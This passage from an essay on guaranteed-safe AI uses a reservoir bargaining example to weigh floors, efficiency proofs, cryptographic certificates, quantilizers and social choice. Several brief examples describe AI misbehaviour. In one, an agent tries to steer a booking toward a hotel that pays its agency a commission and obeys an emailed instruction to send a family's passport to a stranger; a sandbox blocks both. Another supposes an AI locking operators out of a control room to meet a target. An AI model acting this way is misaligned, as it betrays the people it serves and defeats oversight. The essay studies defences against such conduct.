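This checker recomputes the answer instead of using a certificate, which is practical when the answer is quick to compute and essentially unique. Even then, the program must be fast enough for regular use. An earlier verified program for continuous trading, which follows the opening auction, took a few days to process ten million orders. Garg and Sarswat (2024), in *Efficient and Verified Continuous Double Auctions*, cut this to a couple of minutes with a better algorithm, making a daily check possible. They also found serious gaps in the specification of a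 component from Coq's standard library. A proof establishes only what its specification states, and even software that experts trust can have an incomplete specification.

### Private payoffs

To check the certificate by hand, Town has to see Farms' payoffs. Farms may not want to show them, because they could reveal its finances or weaken its position in later negotiations.

A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. *Efficient Representation of Numerical Optimization Problems for SNARKs* (Angel, Blumberg and colleagues, 2022) introduces Otti, a compiler for such proofs. SNARKs are short cryptographic proofs that are quick to check. Otti is designed for programs that contain optimisation problems, including linear programs, so in principle it applies to the problems behind most of the certificates described so far.

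Their example is a school that wants to keep its admissions criteria secret. The school first *commits* to the criteria, which keeps them hidden but prevents the school from changing them later. After the students apply, it commits to their materials. Angel and colleagues explain that the school can then prove that it admitted the best applicants by its own criteria, without revealing the criteria or anything about individual students.

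For the reservoir, Town and Farms would each commit to their payoffs. The selector would then prove that it knows both payoffs that match the commitments and state values that pass every test.

Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, describes how to translate such a statement into arithmetic, so that it becomes 0 if it is true and a positive number if it is false. An equation becomes the square of the difference between its two sides, "and" becomes addition, "or" becomes multiplication, and an inequality becomes 0 if it holds and 1 if it fails.

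With weights of 3 and 4, the reservoir's certificate contains six claims: the five Bellman inequalities hold, and the selected policy's score equals the number for day one. Each claim has a term that is 0 if the claim holds and positive otherwise. For sharing and repairing, all six terms are 0, so their sum is 0. If the selector chose coasting instead, the last term would be (35 − 48)² = 169. If the selector published 33 for day two instead of 34, the term for repairing would be 1. A certificate is valid exactly when the sum is 0, and a cryptographic proof can establish this while hiding the terms.

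This privacy has limits. Whoever produces the proof must know the data, so the selector still sees the payoffs. Town can also learn about Farms' payoffs from the chosen policy. If sharing and repairing is the Nash outcome, Town can deduce that Farms values having all the water at most twice as much as sharing and repairing. A commitment stops Farms from changing its stated payoffs later, but not from misstating them in the first place. Secrecy makes exaggeration harder to spot, because Town can't compare Farms' figures with crop prices.

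Cryptographic proofs also require the parties to trust more. Someone with enough computing power, or a way to break the underlying cryptography, could forge a SNARK, whereas an exact checker can't accept a false set of inequalities. Gabbay adds that such a certificate doesn't prove that the policy condition was wisely chosen, that the compiler has no bugs, or that the system's parameters were managed properly. Gabbay also describes turning the logic into an efficient cryptographic scheme as ongoing work.

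### Checking before the AI acts

The parties could also make the AI's access to the gates depend on the check. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, propose this for AI agents that work for one party under an agreement with another. The parties write the agreement in a formal language. The agent runs inside a sandbox, the "Airlock", which controls every tool that the agreement covers. Before each use of a tool, the agent must supply a proof that the action keeps the agreement whatever happens next. The Airlock runs the action only if the proof is correct.

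In their example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to book a three-night trip. Spending may not exceed €2,000, and every hotel needs a rating of at least 7 out of 10 from a model that both sides chose beforehand. The agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no rating, so the agent cannot prove that the booking follows the rules. The agent requests a rating, and the hotel gets a 5. The agent then tries to send the family's passport to a stranger, as an email instructed, and the Airlock blocks that too. Once the agent proves that the rooms are confirmed and the visa granted, the Airlock pays the agency €300 that it has held since the start. If 30 days pass first, the family gets the money back.

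Neither side has to trust the other or the agent. Before signing, both can use *remote attestation*, in which a machine proves what code it has loaded, to confirm which software the Airlock is running. For the reservoir, the parties could use this to check that the deployed policy is the certified one. They still have to trust the proof checker, the Airlock's software and the descriptions of the tools. For example, a booking confirmation protects the family only if the hotel honours it.

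Ciliberto and colleagues guarantee that the agent keeps the agreement, but the agreement in the example contains only limits and a goal. If two hotels qualify, the agent may still book the one that is worse for the family and better for the agency. However, a clause can be any precise statement, so in principle the parties could require a valid certificate that the outcome is efficient, or that it is the Nash outcome, before the AI may open a gate.

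### Cheaper proofs

Proving software correct historically took experts years, which put verified checkers out of most parties' reach, but AI is changing that. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its model Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) puts the total length of the proofs at 180 million lines.

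Nobody has to read those lines. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense, because a small, verified proof checker rejects every invalid proof and the model tries again. An untrusted AI can therefore write both the certificate and the proof that the certificate's checker is correct.

Still, the results are only indirect evidence about checkers for efficiency. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that 239 test programs won't crash on inputs under 64 MB, within a model of the computing environment. A checker could meet that standard and still accept a wrong certificate. To rule this out, someone has to state what a correct certificate is and prove that the checker accepts nothing else, as Chatterjee and colleagues did. The parties have to be able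 to read that statement, which is short.

### Access and ability

A party may have the right to check a certificate but be unable to do it. McConnell and colleagues insist that the checker must be simple and that the user must also find it easy to understand why the witness proves the answer. Town may employ an engineer who can follow the argument about scores. If Farms consists of thirty families without an engineer, it has to rely on someone else's judgement, and it matters whether Farms or the selector pays that person.

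Computing power is a smaller obstacle for models of modest size. Anyone can manage thirty seconds of computation on four processor cores. But the certificates for yes-or-no problems took far longer to check than to produce, and models above ten million states may have no complete certificate. The parties could agree on a coarser model that they can all check, but it would describe the reservoir less accurately.

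If the selector supplies the only checker, the certificate helps the parties little, because they still rely on the selector's software. They can avoid this by specifying the certificate's format in the agreement, before anyone computes anything. Each party can then write or commission its own checker, and if two checkers disagree, at least one of them is faulty.

The agreement also has to specify what happens when a check fails. A failed check means that the policy or the certificate is wrong, but it doesn't show which one. An honest selector can publish the right policy with an invalid certificate because of careless rounding, so a single failure is weak evidence of cheating. The selector should get a chance to correct the error by a deadline.

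Whether the right to check is useful depends on the remedy if the deadline passes. Suppose the selector proposes the lottery worth (9, 4.5), although Farms is due 6 under the Nash rule. Farms can prove the breach, because sharing and repairing has ratios that add up to 2.22. But if the gates stay shut after a failed check, Farms gets nothing if it objects and 4.5 if it keeps quiet.

A better remedy is to let any party submit a replacement policy with its own certificate, and to adopt the first one that passes an exact check. Farms would submit sharing and repairing with the numbers 34 and 48. Town couldn't fairly object that Farms had computed it, because the proof doesn't depend on who found the policy. The Nash rule also fixes the payoffs, so Farms couldn't choose ones that favour itself. Farms would need a solver as well as a checker, but it could hire a solver without trusting it.

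## Does guaranteed-safe AI need proofs of efficiency at all?

Certifying a bargain takes much more work than certifying floors, and some of the founding texts of guaranteed safe AI suggest that floors are enough. Others imply that a safe system also has to be efficient, because otherwise people will choose an unsafe one. A third view is that the parties need proof that the AI follows the rule they agreed on.

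### Limits as a sufficient condition for safety

Davidad (Dalrymple's online name) gave the case for limits as the *Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis*, where "deontic" means concerned with duties and prohibitions. According to the hypothesis, people can find a set of features of possible futures that they understand and that can feasibly be kept near zero with technology that science can reach. If all the features stay near zero, humanity is very likely to avoid an existential catastrophe.

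In *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, Kolly and Segerie illustrate this with Davidad's example that keeping the sound below 80 decibels protects your hearing even if you don't understand music.

For the reservoir, the features could be the amounts by which Town's and Farms' payoffs fall short of 4. Coasting keeps both at zero. Because the features describe individual courses of events rather than averages, requiring them to stay at zero also rules out a coin toss between the two releases, which floors on expected payoffs would allow.

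In a comment on the plan, Davidad says he wants the limits to contain the worst harms and also secure "some baseline minimum of good things", such as enough resources for everyone to keep at least their previous standard of living. He points out that laws, which also set precise limits on clearly bad things, seem to have done a great deal to reduce them.

Dalrymple and colleagues' definition of guaranteed safe AI doesn't require the system to be as good as possible, which fits the view that it doesn't need proofs of efficiency.

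The hypothesis only concerns existential safety, so it could be true even if every safe system wasted water. How much the waste matters depends partly on how long it lasts. Davidad hopes to find limits that keep people safe for a few weeks, until someone finds a better solution. Kolly and Segerie object that relying on a partial solution for decades could be risky when the AI has so much influence. Davidad's own post suggests that the founding coalition might set the time limit for the top-level policy at some number of decades. If the reservoir coasts through every dry year for that long, Town loses 3 and Farms loses 1 each time.

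### Optimising imperfect numbers

A stronger argument for stopping at limits is that optimising hard for a utility function can do harm if the function leaves something out. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) gives the example of an AI that tries to make as much money as possible on the stock market, even if this causes a crash. Taylor proposed a milder agent, the *quantilizer*, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. A 0.1-quantilizer starts from a distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a human operator might take, ranks them by expected utility, and picks at random from the top tenth.

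Suppose the reservoir's operators have repaired the channel in one dry year out of 20 and coasted in the other 19. The top tenth of their behaviour, ranked by total payoff, consists of the 5% of years with repairs and another 5% with coasting. A 0.1-quantilizer therefore repairs half the time, which gives expected payoffs of (6.5, 5.5).

Suppose that repairs also kill the river's fish, an effect the model leaves out. The operators do this damage in 5% of dry years, the quantilizer in 50%, and an AI that maximises the total payoff in all of them. Taylor proved that a 0.1-quantilizer's expected harm is at most ten times that of the behaviour it imitates, because choosing from a tenth of the distribution can't make any action more than ten times as likely. The maximiser has no such limit, and would repair in every dry year even if the operators had done so only once in a thousand years.

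The quantilizer's policy fails an exact test of efficiency, since (8, 6) is better for both parties. It would pass if the parties, out of caution, allowed only policies that make no plan more than ten times as likely as the operators do. Under this limit, the AI may repair at most half the time and may never use either release. With equal weights and a multiplier of 4 on the limit for repairs, no permitted policy scores above 10 + 4 × 0.5 = 12, which is the quantilizer's score. So the over-optimisation argument doesn't rule out efficiency certificates, but it is a reason to certify efficiency within cautious limits.

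MIRI notes that quantilizers depend heavily on the choice of distribution and behave poorly in repeated games. If an AI quantilized two decisions separately, a harmful pair of actions could become a hundred times as likely.

Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, go further and give up maximising altogether. Their agent receives an *aspiration set*, a convex set of acceptable expected totals, and a model of the world in which no state can recur. At each step it picks one candidate action freely, along with others that can pull the expected totals back towards the set. A linear program then sets the probabilities of these actions, making the freely chosen one as likely as possible while guaranteeing that the expected totals end up inside the set. Dima and colleagues present this as a verifiable guarantee in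 the sense used for guaranteed safe AI.

For the reservoir, the aspiration could be that each party gets between 5 and 6. Coasting and the coin toss between the releases both meet it. The agent can choose between them on other grounds, such as low variance, which favours coasting. It could also prefer to stay close to a default policy, or to avoid states from which it could make the world very unpredictable if it malfunctioned. Dima and colleagues advise against maximising or minimising these criteria either, and would only make the agent more likely to take actions that do well on them.

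No efficient policy meets this aspiration, because (8, 6) is at least as good for both parties as anything in the set, and it gives Town too much. Dima and colleagues don't consider this wasteful, because they don't assume that more of a measured quantity is always better. Pareto optimality is defined only once someone has specified which direction counts as an improvement.

Their argument supports upper limits as well as floors, because with floors alone the selector is still free to maximise something. Dalrymple's original thesis for ARIA asked for policies that combine certified limits with high performance, but such a policy might still push hard on an objective that nobody has certified. Even with a modest target, such as delivering between 5 and 6 units, an AI might lock the operators out of the control room to make sure of meeting it, so the parties would need a separate limit against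 that.

### Waste as a reason to leave

A safe system protects people only if the parties use it. Critch considers two parties who might share an AI, such as a couple buying a household robot or two nations deploying a very powerful system. If they can't agree on its policy, each may prefer its own system. The couple's robots could then carry on their domestic disputes, and the nations could enter an arms race that leaves less time to make either system safe. Critch adds that the parties are more likely to give up on cooperation if the bargaining is difficult.

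Suppose Farms could earn 5.5 by drilling its own wells. It would leave a system that coasts, which gives it 5, and stay in one that repairs the channel, which gives it 6. A floor of 4 wouldn't be enough to keep it in the system.

However, Farms only needs to know that 6 is more than 5.5, which it can check without comparing the policy with any others. Critch's argument is therefore mainly an argument for good payoffs and easy bargaining. A proof of efficiency helps if Farms suspects that the selector is holding back a better deal, or if the parties would otherwise keep negotiating for one.

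Dalrymple makes a similar point about safe AI in general. He argues in his thesis that a system's safety doesn't matter unless the system is "an acceptable substitute for less safe alternatives". He estimated that rival developers could rationally agree to build only AI with quantitative guarantees if this ended the period of acute risk within 15 years and produced more than 5% of unconstrained AI's potential value in the meantime.

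A small game-theoretic model supports the estimate. Two players each choose the safe path or the mainstream one. The safe path earns a fraction of the mainstream value for some years and the full value afterwards, and the model discounts the future by about 5% a year. If the safe path earns 16.9% of the mainstream value for ten years, it keeps about 66% of the total value.

By the same arithmetic, the safe path would still keep about 62% of the total if inefficient policies cut the interim fraction from 16.9% to 5%, but only 55% if the delay grew from ten years to fifteen. Efficiency has some value in this model, but not enough to justify delaying for years to prove it.

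The model also assumes that a player who loses the race to a safe design still gets at least 99% of the winner's payoff. Dalrymple justifies this by saying that a safe design would be "multilateralist". Floors don't guarantee that share. In the reservoir example with floors of 4, Town gets about 9.3 if it controls the selector and 4, or 43% as much, if Farms does. Both outcomes are efficient, so a proof of efficiency wouldn't help Town.

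### The agreed rule

Kolly and Segerie describe Davidad's plan as replacing a full account of human values with a political bargain. They say the bargain would have to settle whether the stakeholders are countries, religions, companies or future generations, who represents them, what weight each gets, and how to measure their gains and losses. If the parties manage to settle all that, they will want evidence that the AI follows the result, which is the main reason to prove that it follows the agreed rule instead of proving efficiency.

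Social choice theory, the study of how groups combine conflicting preferences, has supplied much of the groundwork. *Social Choice for AI Alignment* (Conitzer, Freedman et al., 2024) argues that the theory should guide how developers combine conflicting human feedback. Jobst Heitzig, a co-author, also worked on the aspiration-based agents, so the same person can hold that AI should avoid maximising and that it should respect a collective choice.

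The 2025 edition of *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls disagreement over how AI should behave "a fundamentally unsolvable problem". It recommends developing accepted procedures for managing the disagreement, as voting does in many institutions, and suggests combining social choice with multi-objective methods. *Policy Aggregation* does this for Markov decision processes. It describes each party's ranking of policies by the volumes of regions in the set of possible occupancies, so that voting rules such as approval voting can apply to infinitely many policies.

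*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to the whole development process and identifies a series of collective decisions, beginning with whether to build the system at all. The axioms of social choice theory then provide tests of how well a system responds to people's preferences.

A policy can be wasteful even when there is a valid proof that the AI followed the agreed rule. For example, the veto rule by Dong and colleagues allows coasting. The waste comes from the rule the parties chose, not from an error in the proof. The parties can ask the selector to publish any policy that is better for everyone, and then decide whether to change the rule.

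### Options between floors and a full proof

Several weaker proofs are available. This is how they sort five policies for the reservoir, with equal weights for the total:

| Policy | Payoffs | Floors of 4 | Total within 15% of the best | Better than coasting for both | Efficient | Nash outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coast | (5, 5) | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Quantilizer | (6.5, 5.5) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
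| Release to Town | (12, 0) | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Lottery favouring Town | (9, 4.5) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Share, then repair | (8, 6) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

**A certified gap.** With a 15% tolerance, the quantilizer passes and coasting fails, so the tolerance limits waste without requiring the AI to maximise. But releasing everything to Town also passes, so the parties need the floors as well. With both, Farms could still get anything from 4 to 8. By the square-root law, even a 1% tolerance on the Nash product could let the selector change a party's gain by 10%.

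The parties could require a policy that both prefer to the status quo. If the operators coast today, this leaves Town between 5 and 8.7 and Farms between 5 and 7.5, a narrower range than the floors allow. Davidad already relies on a similar condition. He hypothesizes that switching to his approach could become "a strong Pareto improvement for an implementation-adequate coalition", meaning that it would benefit every member of a group large enough to carry it out. Dalrymple and colleagues also define harm relative to a default. An event harms someone if it leaves them worse off than the default and a different event would have left them better off.

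This proof doesn't require much of the world model, because people have watched the status quo for years. But a policy worth (5.01, 5.01) would pass. The requirement would also block every change if the operators released all the water to Town today, because no policy could then be better for both.

*Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (2026) presents an algorithm that doesn't require stakeholders to state their payoffs. Given a menu of possible deployments, it asks them only whether they accept or reject an option, using as few questions as possible. It either finds a choice that everyone accepts or correctly concludes that none exists. The choice may be a lottery, such as sending 90% of users to a powerful but risky model and 10% to a robust one.

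Suppose the menu contains only the two releases. With floors of 4, Town and Farms would each reject one of them but accept a coin toss. If the floors were 8 for Town and 6 for Farms, Town would need its release at least two thirds of the time and Farms would need its own at least 60% of the time. These shares add up to more than 100%, which proves that no lottery satisfies both. Like any method based on acceptance, checking lotteries against floors doesn't determine which acceptable lottery to choose.

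The parties can also agree on a program and its inputs, then require remote attestation or a cryptographic proof that the selector ran that program on those inputs. This is most useful when the parties rule out lotteries, since an efficient policy may then have no short certificate, or when the procedure is a simulated negotiation that produces no weights. It stops a selector from rerunning a solver until it returns a policy that favors someone the selector wants to help. The proof doesn't show that the program finds good policies, so it can be valid even when the agreed solver returns a bad one.

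I would expect most parties to want the floors plus one of these, with the choice depending on three facts about their situation.

### How good are the utility functions?

Every proof about payoffs depends on the utility functions, but proving the floors requires knowing less about them. The parties need to know only that a payoff is really above 4, whereas to prove efficiency they also need to know whether each party is really better off at 8 than at 5, for every policy the selector could have chosen.

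Dalrymple and colleagues give reasons for doubt. Most sources of data about people's preferences can't identify a unique reward function, even with unlimited data. A proxy for harm can also match human judgement in normal situations but fail once a system optimises against it. The second problem also affects floors if the AI can raise a measured payoff without helping the party.

The parties could test whether their stated utilities are good enough to optimise. They could compute an efficient policy and a milder one from those utilities, describe the likely results without saying which is which, and ask each party to choose. If people regularly preferred the milder policy, the utilities would not be good enough. Davidad's plan includes a similar search, in which AI services look for futures that satisfy everything people have asked for but that people would strongly dislike. I expect stated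 utilities to be more reliable for water deliveries or electricity bills than for a system that affects most of a person's life.

### How much lies above the floors?

If the floors are close to the frontier, an efficiency proof adds little. With floors of 7.9 for Town and 5.9 for Farms, Town can get at most about 8.07 and Farms at most 6.05. The parties could find such floors by raising them until a certificate showed that no policy could meet higher ones. This would prove near-efficiency using only limits, so much of the dispute is about how far to raise the floors.

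A selector can compute how much room there is above the floors in one model, but that doesn't settle how much there is in AI applications generally. Experiments by Dong and colleagues suggest there can be a lot: their acceptability tests often passed options that some voters rejected, even though another option had everyone's approval.

The most relevant evidence would come from real controllers. Dalrymple's thesis called for a learned controller with proved safety bounds that outperformed uncertified ones in simulation, but ARIA stopped the part of the programme meant to build it. Comparing such a controller with uncertified ones would show how much value certified limits leave unused, especially if the researchers reported each party's payoff as well as the total.

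### Who is the selector?

Floors are safer when whoever sets them has no stake in the outcome. Today, frontier AI companies set many of their own limits. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) finds that these companies have set thresholds for dangerous capabilities ad hoc, with limited justification, and that the thresholds differ in scope, specificity and the risks they cover. In a 2024 survey cited by *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 51% to 78% of experts agreed that third parties should set thresholds for intolerable risks.

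These thresholds concern catastrophes, where most people want the same thing, so they are little evidence of how a company would divide benefits between its customers. But they show that outsiders often can't tell why a developer set a threshold where it did. Bachmann and colleagues add that a small number of people make many of the important design choices. They want the weights of different groups decided democratically, for instance by a deliberative council with expert advisers, so that nobody can override the public's input with a technical argument.

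Town and Farms could find out how much it matters who selects the policy by having each side choose it for the same ten simulated dry years, subject to the same floors. If Farms' payoff swings between 4 and 8 depending on who chooses, the parties need a proof that the policy follows the agreed rule. If it stays near 6 either way, the floors and a published list of payoffs would probably be enough.
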